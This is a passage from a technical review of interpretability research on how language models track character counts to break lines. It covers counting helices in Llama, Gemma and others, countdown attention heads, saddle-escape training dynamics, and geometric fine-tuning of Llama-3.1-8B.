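All seven probes are much weaker than Haiku's, which had an R² of 0.985. If the counts were spread evenly up to 150, an R² of 0.87 would mean a typical error of about 16 characters, and 0.49 would mean about 31. The Gemma-3 models probably could not predict most newlines correctly if their own counts were off by 31 characters. Pythia-160m also has a slightly better probe than Pythia-410m, although it predicts far fewer newlines. The R² of a linear probe is therefore a poor guide to how well a model counts, perhaps because a single direction captures only part of a curved representation.

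In every model except GPT-2, three principal components capture 94% to 98% of the variance of the averages, while in Haiku it takes six to capture 95%. T-Tech found the cleanest helix in the first three components and a less consistent pattern in the next three, where Haiku's curve still twists. On the Fourier account, a curve with fewer components lacks the faster waves that separate neighbouring counts, so these models may count less precisely than Haiku. The difference could also come from the data, because T-Tech used one line width, whereas the Haiku averages mix 28 widths, which could add components.

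GPT-2's averages give little evidence of an organized curve. Their first three principal components capture 79% of the variance, slightly less than the 83% expected from a long random walk in many dimensions.

T-Tech found count features in published dictionaries for three of the models, and these features showed the same divide. One Llama feature peaks about 62 characters into the line and one Gemma-2 feature at about 69. GPT-2's features are less regular and respond more to the ends of the range. The researchers then projected the average activations onto the space spanned by each model's count features. In Llama and Gemma-2 the projected curve nearly matched the original, but in GPT-2 it did not. This test is easier to pass than the one on Haiku, where Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt the curve from the features' actual activities, because the space spanned by the features can contain the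 curve even if their activities don't trace it.

### Does the curve repeat every 155 characters?

T-Tech calculated its period of about 155 characters by measuring the angle of each count's average in the plane of the first two components and fitting a straight line to the angles. The text was 150 characters wide, so this period may reflect the range of counts in the data more than anything in the models.

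A simple example shows how this could happen. Let x go from 0 at the start of the line to 1 at the end, and let the average activations follow the path

(cos πx, cos 2πx)

This curve is an arch. The first coordinate falls steadily along the line, while the second falls and then rises. Nothing in the curve repeats, but T-Tech's procedure still finds a "period" in it. Smooth data often produce this shape under PCA, as with the horseshoes in the congressional votes.

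| Path | Average turn per character | Fitted period | R² of the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.94° | 154.7 | 0.983 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.90° | 154.2 | 0.977 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.76° | 155.1 | 0.930 |
| GPT-2 | 1.82° | 177.1 | 0.894 |
| Arch, 150 characters long | 1.8° | about 170 | 0.99 |

If the line were 300 characters long, the same arch would have a fitted period of about 340. So neither a good fit nor a period slightly longer than the line is evidence of a repeating helix. The average turns also show that no model's curve completes a full circle within the data. Llama's curve turns by an average of 1.94° per character, or about 290° over the whole line. The fitted period is shorter than this average implies because the curve turns fastest in the middle of the line, and the middle strongly influences the slope of the fit.

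T-Tech also reports that the curve turns counterclockwise in Llama and Qwen3 and clockwise in Gemma-2 and GPT-2. This difference has no meaning, because the sign of each PCA component is arbitrary and flipping one reverses the rotation.

Todd and colleagues found almost the same period, 154.77 characters, in Llama-3.1-8B. They used the same range of counts and the same text width, so their result doesn't settle the question. But they also found a third component that rises almost steadily along the line, whereas the next wave in the arch's series would go up and down. Over this range, Llama's curve therefore looks like a piece of a helix.

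They also tested whether the helix keeps turning. When they raised the maximum count from 150 to 300, the share of variance that an ideal helix explained across individual tokens fell from 69% to 18%. The activations don't make a second turn in the three dimensions that the researchers had fitted to the shorter range, but they could make one in other dimensions. Repeating the PCA on text wrapped at 75 and 300 characters would directly test whether the period comes from the model, in which case it should stay near 155, or from the data, in which case it should change with the line width.

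The boundary heads work whether or not the curve would repeat beyond the range of counts that occur, because a head can shift each point along the curve within that range.

### Whether Llama uses its curve

T-Tech describes its probes as correlational and did not test whether the models use the directions it found. Todd and colleagues did test this for Llama-3.1-8B before fine-tuning it. At widths up to 300 characters, the model's first predicted newline was on average 13.5 characters from the correct place, but 32.9 characters when it had seen only one to three earlier lines. Most predictions were close to the correct place, but a minority came 40 to more than 100 characters too early and raised the average considerably.

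Todd and colleagues' linear probe worked best at layer 5, as in T-Tech's study, and reached an R² of 0.86 there. Removing the three components that hold 96.8% of the variance of the averages raised the error at a width of 150 from 7.6 to 22.5 characters, and the damage grew with line width. Removing three random directions had no effect.

The researchers also removed the three directions that their probes used to read an ideal helix: a cosine and a sine with a period of 155, and a steadily rising count. This had little effect at widths up to 150, so the model evidently does not need the directions from which a probe reads the count most easily. The ablation therefore supports the curve that PCA finds in the averages as a description of what the model uses, but not the idealized helix.

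Researchers have found the curve in several model families, with causal evidence for it in Llama as well as in Haiku. There is much less evidence for the later steps. Neither replication examined the attention heads that build the count, looked for boundary heads or inserted distracting strings such as "@@". Gurnee and colleagues published attribution graphs of a line-breaking prompt for Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B. These could help someone find the relevant heads, but the graphs alone don't show that those models compare the count and the width as Haiku does.

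### Comparing two quantities without a curve

A model can store counts on a curve without using the curve to compare them. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) traced how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct picks the larger of two two-digit numbers. The model's activations for numbers lie on a curve, but changing them along a single direction for each number was enough to change the answer.

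An attention head in layer 14 begins the comparison by attending to the first number, whatever its value, and copying its size to the position of the second number. The model represents the two sizes in nearly perpendicular directions, so together they form a flat grid. Six neurons in the next multi-layer perceptron respond to limited regions of this grid, for instance by comparing the numbers only within a certain range. Six neurons in the following layer combine these partial results into a signal for which number is larger.

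A boundary head's attention instead depends on whether the two quantities match. Qwen's method is more like the last step of line-breaking in Haiku, where a flat surface separates the words that fit from those that don't. A model could also use Qwen's method to find the end of a line, copying the line width to the current token and leaving the comparison to later layers. Nobody has ruled this out for the open models that have a counting curve.

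The two tasks may call for different methods. A model can pick the larger number using only the sign of the difference, but to break lines it needs the difference itself, accurate to about a character near the end of the line. Hindupur and colleagues also caution that they showed only that the single directions are sufficient to change the answer. Qwen may also compare the numbers in other ways, possibly using the curve.

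### Counting down to a target length

The best evidence that another model aligns two curves comes from a different task. In July 2026, Dunefsky and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct for sentences of a given length that end in a given word, such as a 10-word sentence ending in "telescope". For targets of up to 10 words, the sentences almost always had exactly the right length. The errors grew slowly for longer targets, but the median error was still under four words when the target was 24.

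To find where the model keeps the target length, the team patched activations between prompts that asked for sentences with the same final word but different lengths. Suppose one prompt asks for 12 words ending in "telescope", another asks for 8 words with the same ending, and the model's two sentences begin with the same seven words. The researchers stopped the longer sentence after those seven words, inserted activations from the 8-word prompt, and measured whether the model now favoured "telescope" as the next word. Patching the token "-word", which follows the number in the prompt, had a strong effect from about layer 4 to layer 18 and almost none after that, so later tokens must get the target length from "-word" by layer 18.

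Only three attention heads in layer 18 wrote a noticeable amount when they attended to "-word". One had its largest output fairly early in the sentence, another became active around the middle, and the third was strongest at the end. Their combined output peaked just before the target length, whatever that length was. These countdown heads have overlapping ranges like Haiku's boundary heads, but Haiku's cover only the last part of a line. The team identified the countdown heads by the size of their outputs and did not report removing them, so it is unclear how badly the model would count without them.

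The prompt in this task includes the target length, while a model that breaks lines must infer the width. The team's patching experiment on closing backticks is closer to line-breaking, because the model has to infer the length from earlier strings. The strings in the prompt had 30, 40 or 50 characters, and the team inserted activations from strings of 10 to 24 characters. The predicted length of the next string was then nearly as close to the shorter length as when the model had read the shorter strings themselves. The closing delimiter thus plays much the same role as the newline in Haiku, which holds the length of the line it ends.

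The heads also seem to use a common code for different kinds of length. The team compared the keys at "-word" with those at the ends of random strings and of DNA sequences. For each length in one kind of prompt, they found the length in another kind whose key was most similar. The matching lengths were nearly proportional (r² between 0.93 and 0.97), as if words converted to characters at a fixed rate.

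To see how the heads compare position with length, the researchers used strings of 5 to 49 characters. They took keys from the closing delimiter of the second string and queries from every position in the third, then subtracted the average from each set. Both sets lay on curves. For two of the three heads, each query was most similar to the key for a string whose length equaled the query's position in its own string. The other head matched each position with a longer length, so it responded earlier.

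The similarities also ring, meaning that they fall away from the best match and then rise slightly at greater distances. Subtracting the averages forces some similarities to be negative, but it doesn't force them to rise again. These keys and queries come from the model as it reads text, so the result complements the Haiku analysis, which passed probe vectors through a head's weights. The result is good evidence that two models from different companies use the same kind of comparison, but it doesn't show that Llama uses these heads to break lines, since none of the prompts contained wrapped text.

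### Where else the countdown appears

Dunefsky and colleagues then searched ordinary text for other uses of the countdown. Each probe was layer 18's average attention output at a fixed distance from the end of the sentence, such as two words, minus the average at all other positions. They ran the probes on 10,000 samples from the Pile and 5,000 chatbot conversations. An AI model summarized the passages where the probes responded strongly, and the researchers chose the most interesting ones.

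In some of these passages the length was known in advance. The probes responded at the end of SHA-256 hashes, which have 64 hexadecimal characters, and near the end of tweets quoted in news articles, where the model has to recognize that it is reading a tweet before it can use the 280-character limit. In others the model had to infer the length from earlier examples, such as DNA sequences and space-padded cells in text tables. The probes also responded while a model listed a promised number of coin tosses, wrote out a rounded number, and composed a haiku. The team got the idea for its experiments with repeated strings from the DNA passages.

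These examples suggest that the heads have many uses, but they are weaker evidence than the patching experiments. The researchers selected the examples from the strongest responses, so they don't indicate how often the probes respond to text without a countdown. The probes also read the output of the whole attention layer, which includes more than the three heads.

In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) found a related signal for the remaining length of a whole answer. They trained linear probes on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to predict how many tokens of a response were left. On school maths problems, the probe for Llama-3.1-8B was off by 37 tokens on average, compared with 70 for a constant guess. Adding the probe's direction to the activations made the answers longer, and subtracting it made them shorter.

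In a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, the estimate rose by 73 tokens on average when the model wrote "Wait", a word that often comes before a correction. The model may represent a longer remaining response at that point, or the probe may only be detecting the word "Wait". Nobody has tested whether this estimate and the countdown heads share a mechanism. The estimate could come from a quite different computation, because a response has no fixed length to compare with a position.

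### Brackets, indentation and tables

Results for other ordered quantities are more mixed. Bassi and Tomar studied five of them in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B: the nesting depth of brackets, the indentation depth of Python code, the row and column of a table cell, and the order of magnitude of a number. They trained probes for each quantity and applied PCA to the average activations for each of its values.

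| Quantity | Values | Best probe score on new data | Components for 90% of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 0–10 | 53–57% correct | 1 |
| Table column | 0–8 | 98–100% correct | 1 |
| Indentation | 0–5 | 94–95% correct | 2–3 |
| Table row | 0–14 | 75–82% correct | 1–4 |
| Order of magnitude | 0–8 | R² of 0.54–0.69 | 4–5 |

In the results for brackets and columns, one component holds more than 90% of the variance, which is evidence against a strongly bent curve. Bassi and Tomar take it as a replication of the curve in Haiku because they confuse two meanings of "one-dimensional". Haiku's counting curve is one-dimensional in that a single number gives the position along it, but it bends through six dimensions, so a single component can't capture its shape. On a plain circle, the first component holds only half the variance.

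A large share of variance in the first component may not indicate an ordered line. If ten of the eleven bracket depths had the same average activation and only depth 0 differed, the first component would hold all the variance. The data for Gemma-2-2B look rather like this. The average for depth 0 points in its own direction, while the averages for depths 2 to 10 point in nearly the same direction as each other. The probes' scores of 53% to 57% are well above the 9% expected by chance, so the activations contain some information about greater depths. But the main component may show little more than whether the current token is inside any brackets. Four dictionary features that Bassi and Tomar found in several of the tasks likewise respond mainly to a value of zero.

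Bracket depth also doesn't fit their explanation for the difference between tasks. They suggest that simple shapes appear when the model can read the quantity from the current token, and they put bracket depth in this group. But a closing bracket looks the same at every depth, so the model has to compute depth by subtracting the closing brackets so far from the opening ones. This is a running count, much like the number of characters in a line.

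The attention heads' twist scores varied by task and model. For brackets, the highest score in any model was 0.13. For indentation, the highest was 0.80 in Qwen3-4B but only 0.21 and 0.33 in the Gemma models. The scores reflect changes in distance, so they do not capture rotations like the one in Haiku's boundary heads. Qwen's highest-scoring heads for indentation kept the levels roughly in order, but its highest-scoring heads for order of magnitude did not.

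A high score can also arise without any useful rearrangement. In some of Qwen's layers, a single component holds nearly all the variance for indentation. If that component mostly separates one level from the rest, and a head's weights remove it, the distances between levels will change a lot even though the head does nothing with the order of the levels.

Bassi and Tomar also swapped the three main components between tokens with different values. This greatly reduced the probes' accuracy, while swapping random directions barely affected it. The result is almost guaranteed, because the probes read the value from the same differences that define those components. They acknowledge that they have no test of behaviour comparable to those in the line-breaking studies, which measured the model's newline predictions.

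Tables are the only case that both they and Gurnee and colleagues examined. In small synthetic tables, Haiku has families of features that respond to the separators of particular rows or columns. In larger tables, the probe vectors for both row and column show ringing, and in the first three components they form the same baseball-seam shape as the simulated curves. Haiku's column numbers therefore lie on a strongly bent curve, while those in Gemma and Qwen appear close to a straight line. This may reflect a real difference between the models, but it could also come from the methods. The Haiku curves come from probe vectors and larger tables, while the Gemma and Qwen curves come from average activations for at most nine columns. A model could tell so few columns apart with little curvature.

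## How the counting curve forms in training, and what correcting it does

The studies described so far examined models that had finished training. Chaudhari (2026) followed a small transformer as it learned to break lines, and Todd and colleagues (2026) retrained Llama-3.1-8B to store its character counts on a cleaner curve.

### A sudden transition

Chaudhari trained the small transformer on synthetic text with a single line width. The model went through a phase change, a sharp change over a short stretch of training. An ordered, one-dimensional path for the character count appeared in its activations at the same time as it began to predict line breaks accurately.

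Chaudhari also removed the count subspace at different points in training. Early on, this had no effect. As the path formed, the same ablation raised the loss more and more and made the model less likely to predict a newline.

The early result is partly unavoidable, because a model that can't yet predict newlines can't get worse at it. It is still a useful control, because it suggests that those directions weren't already important for something else. We would expect the growing harm later in training if the model comes to depend on the path as it forms. But many other parts of the model change during the same period, so we can't conclude from the timing alone that the path causes the improvement.

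The task was also simpler than Haiku's. With only one line width, a model can store the limit in its weights, as the LSTM trained on *War and Peace* could, and doesn't need boundary heads. If the path still bends as Haiku's does, comparing the count with the width can't be the only reason. The other reason Gurnee and colleagues give, the need to tell nearby counts apart, would then be more important. Chaudhari calls the path a "1D ordinal manifold", a term that would fit a straight line as well as a rippled one.

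### What escaping a saddle means

Chaudhari found that the model's weights showed the signature of "saddle escape" during the transition. A saddle is a point where the loss is flat but rises in some directions and falls in others, like a mountain pass. Training follows the slope, so it is very slow near a saddle and speeds up as it moves away.

A model with two weights is enough to show this. Let its output be the product ab and the target be 1, with the loss

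L = ½(1 − ab)²

At a = b = 0 the slope is zero, because changing one weight alone leaves the product at zero. Increasing both together lowers the loss. With very small training steps, the weights change at the rates

da/dt = b(1 − ab), db/dt = a(1 − ab)

Each weight can grow only if the other isn't zero. If both start at a small value ε, they grow roughly as εeᵗ, and the loss stays close to ½ until their product is large enough to matter.

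| Starting weights | Time until ab = 0.1 | Time until ab = 0.9 | Time between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| 0.01 | 3.5 | 5.7 | 2.2 |
| 0.001 | 5.8 | 8.0 | 2.2 |

Smaller starting weights lengthen the wait but hardly affect the transition, which therefore looks more sudden by comparison.

One of the two signs Chaudhari reports is a temporary direction of negative curvature, along which the loss bends downwards. In the two-weight model, the curvature along a = b is 3ab − 1. It starts at about −1, reaches zero when ab is one third, and ends at 2, so the negative curvature disappears partway through the transition.

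The other sign is that the updates to the attention weights had low rank, meaning they changed the weight matrices along only a few independent directions. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) shows why this happens in a two-layer linear network. Near zero, the weights grow as e^(st) along each pattern in the data, where s is the strength of the correlation between the pattern and the target. Suppose two patterns have strengths of 1 and 0.5, and the weights for both start at 0.001. When the weights for the first pattern reach 1, the weights for the second have reached only about 0.03, so nearly all of the change lies in one direction.

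*Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2025) proves a related but weaker result for deep networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. On the best escape route from the saddle at zero, the strongest direction in layer ℓ is at least ℓ^¼ times as strong as any other, a lower bound of only 2 at layer 16.

In a simplified form of attention without the softmax, however, Zhang and colleagues found that the head with the largest starting weights grows first while the others stay near zero, and the others then follow one at a time. Haiku needs several heads to bend its counting curve. If the same process applied there, the curve might form in steps, gaining a bend as each head grew. Chaudhari describes one main transition, after which the path settles towards its final shape. This is consistent with smaller steps but doesn't show that they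 occur.

### How the starting weights affect the delay

Chaudhari varied α, the scale of the starting weights, and found that the transition came more slowly when α was smaller. The saddle account predicts this, and Zhang and colleagues saw the same trend in simulations of linear networks and simplified attention.

*A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) derives how long the wait should be in a fully connected network with smooth activation functions. Up to constant factors, the wait depends on r, the number of layers that start with small weights of size ε, rather than on the total number of layers.

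| Layers with small starting weights | Escape time grows as | Effect of making ε ten times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A constant | None |
| 2 | log(1/ε) | Adds a fixed delay |
| 3 | 1/ε | Ten times longer |
| 4 | 1/ε² | A hundred times longer |

Chaudhari's trend fits every row but the first. How fast the delay grows would be a stronger test, though the theory may not apply to a transformer. Rawal and DeWeese analysed networks with no attention and no residual stream. In a transformer, the residual stream lets a signal bypass layers with small weights, so those layers may not slow learning as much.

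Saddle escape isn't specific to counting either. When small transformers learn algorithmic tasks, they often stay on a plateau and then improve abruptly. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, identify the slow learning of attention patterns as a key bottleneck. They found that attention improves during the plateau, before performance does, and that directly intervening on attention changes how long the plateau lasts. In line-breaking, the obvious bottleneck is attention to the last newline, because the count starts there. One could test this by fixing a head's attention on the last newline from the start of training. If the phase change then came much earlier, that would indicate that learning where to attend is the slow part.

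It is unknown whether large models also acquire the skill abruptly, but Gopalani and Hu saw two typical features of the plateau, repetitive output and nearly parallel activations, early in the training of Pythia and OLMo, two families of open models. Pythia's developers released copies of the models from throughout training, so a researcher could look for the counting curve in each copy.

### Training the curve instead of the output

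If a model breaks lines badly because its counting curve is noisy, cleaning up the curve should improve its line breaks. Todd and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning two versions of Llama-3.1-8B. They trained one on ordinary next-token prediction and the other using only a loss on the shape of its character-count representation at layer 5, not on its output.

Both versions used low-rank adapters (LoRA), which leave the original weights fixed and train a small correction to each. With a rank of one, as here, the corrected matrix is

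W′ = W + baᵀ

up to a constant factor, where a and b are vectors. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million entries, while its adapter has only 8,192. The adapters covered the attention layers and multi-layer perceptrons in layers 0 to 5. Both versions trained for 400 steps on the same 1,600 web documents, each wrapped at a random width from 20 to 150 characters. The comparison therefore isolates the loss.

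For the geometric version, the team first fitted three linear probes to the original model. Two predict the cosine and sine of the count's position in a cycle of T = 155 characters, and the third predicts the count itself. Together they turn each activation into a point in three dimensions. The target for count v is a point on an ideal helix:

u_v = (cos 2πv/T, sin 2πv/T, v/T)

The third coordinate separates the two ends of the line, which would nearly meet on a circle. Before training, the team rotated the helix to match the original averages and made it 1.2 times as large.

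The loss has two terms:

L = L_mean + λ L_spread

The first term is the average squared distance between the current average for each count, μ̂_v, and its target μ_v, divided by the variance r₀² of the original averages:

L_mean = average over v of ‖μ̂_v − μ_v‖² / r₀²

The second controls how widely individual tokens scatter around the average for their count. If σ is the current scatter and σ₀ the original scatter, then

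L_spread = (σ/σ₀ − τ)²

With τ = 0.5, the training target is half the original scatter. If training reached both targets, the counts would be about 2.4 times as far apart relative to the noise (1.2/0.5). The spread term mattered little, since training without it raised the final error by only half a character.

Todd and colleagues accurately describe this as training without supervision on the output, because the model never learns from this loss when to write a newline. But the loss does use the true character count at every token, so the model learns how far it is from the last newline.

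### How the two versions performed

To score a model, the team took its first predicted newline in each line. If c is the character count at that point, ℓ the length of the next word and m the line width, the offset is

c + ℓ − m

A negative offset means that the next word would have fitted, so the break came too early. An offset of zero or more counts as valid, which agrees with the wrapping rule if ℓ leaves out the word's space. The appendix describes the error as an L1 error, which is the average absolute offset. If valid breaks enter that average with their own offsets, a perfect model wouldn't score zero. On the four Gettysburg lines, counting the spaces, the correct breaks have offsets of 2, 2, 9 and 1, which average 3.5.

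The tests used widths up to 300, twice the largest width in training. The fit is the share of variance across individual tokens that an ideal helix explains.

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Mean error (characters) | Fit to the helix, counts 20–150 | Fit to the helix, counts 20–300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.5 | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.6 | 0.73 | 0.19 |
| Geometric training | 7.3 | 0.93 | 0.34 |

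Geometric training achieved about 70% of the improvement of ordinary fine-tuning. It lowered the error at 95% of the combinations of line width and number of earlier lines, compared with 97% for ordinary fine-tuning. With five or more earlier lines, the two versions' errors were within about 0.4 characters of each other. Most of the difference came from contexts with one to three earlier lines, where ordinary fine-tuning cut the error from 32.9 to 6.8.

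Geometric training lowered scores on other tests somewhat more than ordinary training did. The model lost 2.9 percentage points on MMLU and 2.7 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, while ordinary training lowered the MMLU score by 0.5 points and did not lower the GSM8K score.

Training mostly reduced the size of the errors, not their number. Ordinary fine-tuning only reduced the share of lines broken too early from 33.9% to 29.9%. The geometric version broke lines early more often than the original did, but much closer to the limit. Both kinds of training removed the minority of breaks that came dozens of characters too soon. A slightly noisy count is unlikely to cause errors that large, so the training may have corrected something other than the precision of the count.

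The fits to the helix also show that the version with the lowest error has almost the same helix as the original, so a model can get much better at breaking lines without its helix becoming noticeably cleaner.

### How much the shape matters

Todd and colleagues repeated the experiment with other targets to test how much the helix itself helped, beyond training on the count at all.

| Target | Directions trained | Mean error |
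|---|---|---|
| Ideal helix | All three probes | 7.3 |
| The count itself | Count probe | 7.9 |
| Circle | Cosine and sine probes | 8.2 |
| Evenly spaced straight line | Count probe | 8.4 |
| Original averages, enlarged | All three probes | 9.0 |
| Original averages, enlarged | Three principal components | 9.6 |
| Ideal helix | Three random directions | 10.6 |
| Ideal helix | Three principal components | 13.2 |

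Training a single probe to output the right count gave about 90% of the helix's improvement. The helix was the best target, but most of the benefit came from making the early layers compute the count well. Even a helix in random directions gave nearly half the improvement, although later layers would not be expected to read the count from those directions. To place tokens correctly along any path, the early layers have to compute how many characters have passed, and this may also improve other signals they write.

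The last row is the most surprising, because forcing an ideal helix into the three principal components barely helped, even though removing those components had badly damaged the original model's line breaks. The later layers, which the adapters don't touch, may have learned to read the original curve, in which case a perfect helix might have disrupted that reading as much as it reduced the noise. The error fell to 7.8 when the target kept the original shape and enlarged it by a larger factor, which fits this explanation.

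### Why patching in the better helix fails

If the cleaner helix caused the better line breaks, inserting it into the original model should reproduce them. Todd and colleagues replaced the original model's three helix coordinates at layer 5 with those from a fine-tuned version. The error fell only from 13.5 to 12.9, whether the coordinates came from the geometric version or the ordinary one. This drop is about a tenth of the geometric version's own improvement over the original model.

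The Haiku patches changed the count's value and altered the model's decision. This patch keeps the value the same and is meant to make it more precise, a change that is harder to detect. It also acts on the probe directions, which differ from the principal components.

A two-entry activation shows how far apart those directions can be. Let its first entry be c + n and its second be n, where c is the count and n is noise. The best probe subtracts the second entry from the first and recovers c exactly. The average activation for each count varies only along the first entry, so PCA returns that direction. Removing the first entry leaves only noise, while removing the probe's direction leaves c/2 + n in both entries, so a later layer that reads the first entry can still get information about the count.

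Llama's behaviour resembles this example at ordinary widths, where removing the probes' directions did little harm. Removing them did increasing harm on lines longer than 150 characters, so the original model seems to depend on them there. But the team fitted the probes on shorter lines, and over the longer range even the geometric version follows the helix poorly, with a fit of 0.34. The patch therefore supplies a clean helix only at widths where the model hardly depends on those directions.

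For this reason, the failed patch is weak evidence against the claim that Llama uses its counting curve. The result of ablating the principal components still supports that claim, and the patch didn't test those components. The failure is much stronger evidence against a simple explanation of the fine-tuning result, that the model breaks lines better because later layers read a cleaner helix.

### Where the improvement is

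Replacing the whole activation at layer 5 transferred the full improvement, as it must, since the adapters change only layers 0 to 5. Todd and colleagues then patched only the directions in which the original and geometric versions differed most. With the top 16 directions, the error was 16.1, higher than with no patch. With 64, it was 13.6. With 1,024, a quarter of the total, it fell to 9.3, which is about 68% of the full improvement.

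The useful difference is easier to isolate in later layers. Between layers 14 and 20, 64 directions brought the error to about 9.3, and from layer 25 onwards they came close to the full effect. For the ordinary version, 64 directions recovered nearly everything from layer 8 on. Later layers seem to combine many small changes from layer 5 into a few directions that affect the output.

Todd and colleagues' other experiment suggests what those directions might contain. They trained the same model on questions such as "What month is four months after June?", with a loss on its representations of the starting month and the number of months to add. Accuracy rose from 36.3% to 73.3%. As with line-breaking, patching the trained representations into the original model barely helped (37.3%), but patching the 16 directions of greatest difference raised accuracy to 68.9%.

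Those 16 directions mainly carried the sum of the two numbers, although the loss did not include that sum. When the team replaced the directions' contents with the average over all questions with the same sum, the original model still reached 60.5%. Using the average over questions with the same number of months to add gave only 22.2%. Training the inputs had led the model to compute a cleaner result elsewhere.

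In line-breaking, the corresponding results would be the line width and the characters remaining, which both depend on the count. Better width estimates could also explain why the gains were largest when there were few earlier lines, since each line's length matters most then. Todd and colleagues didn't analyse the line-breaking directions in this way. Researchers could test whether the width estimate improved by probing for it at each newline before and after geometric training, and could measure how much of the gain depends on it by patching only the newlines.
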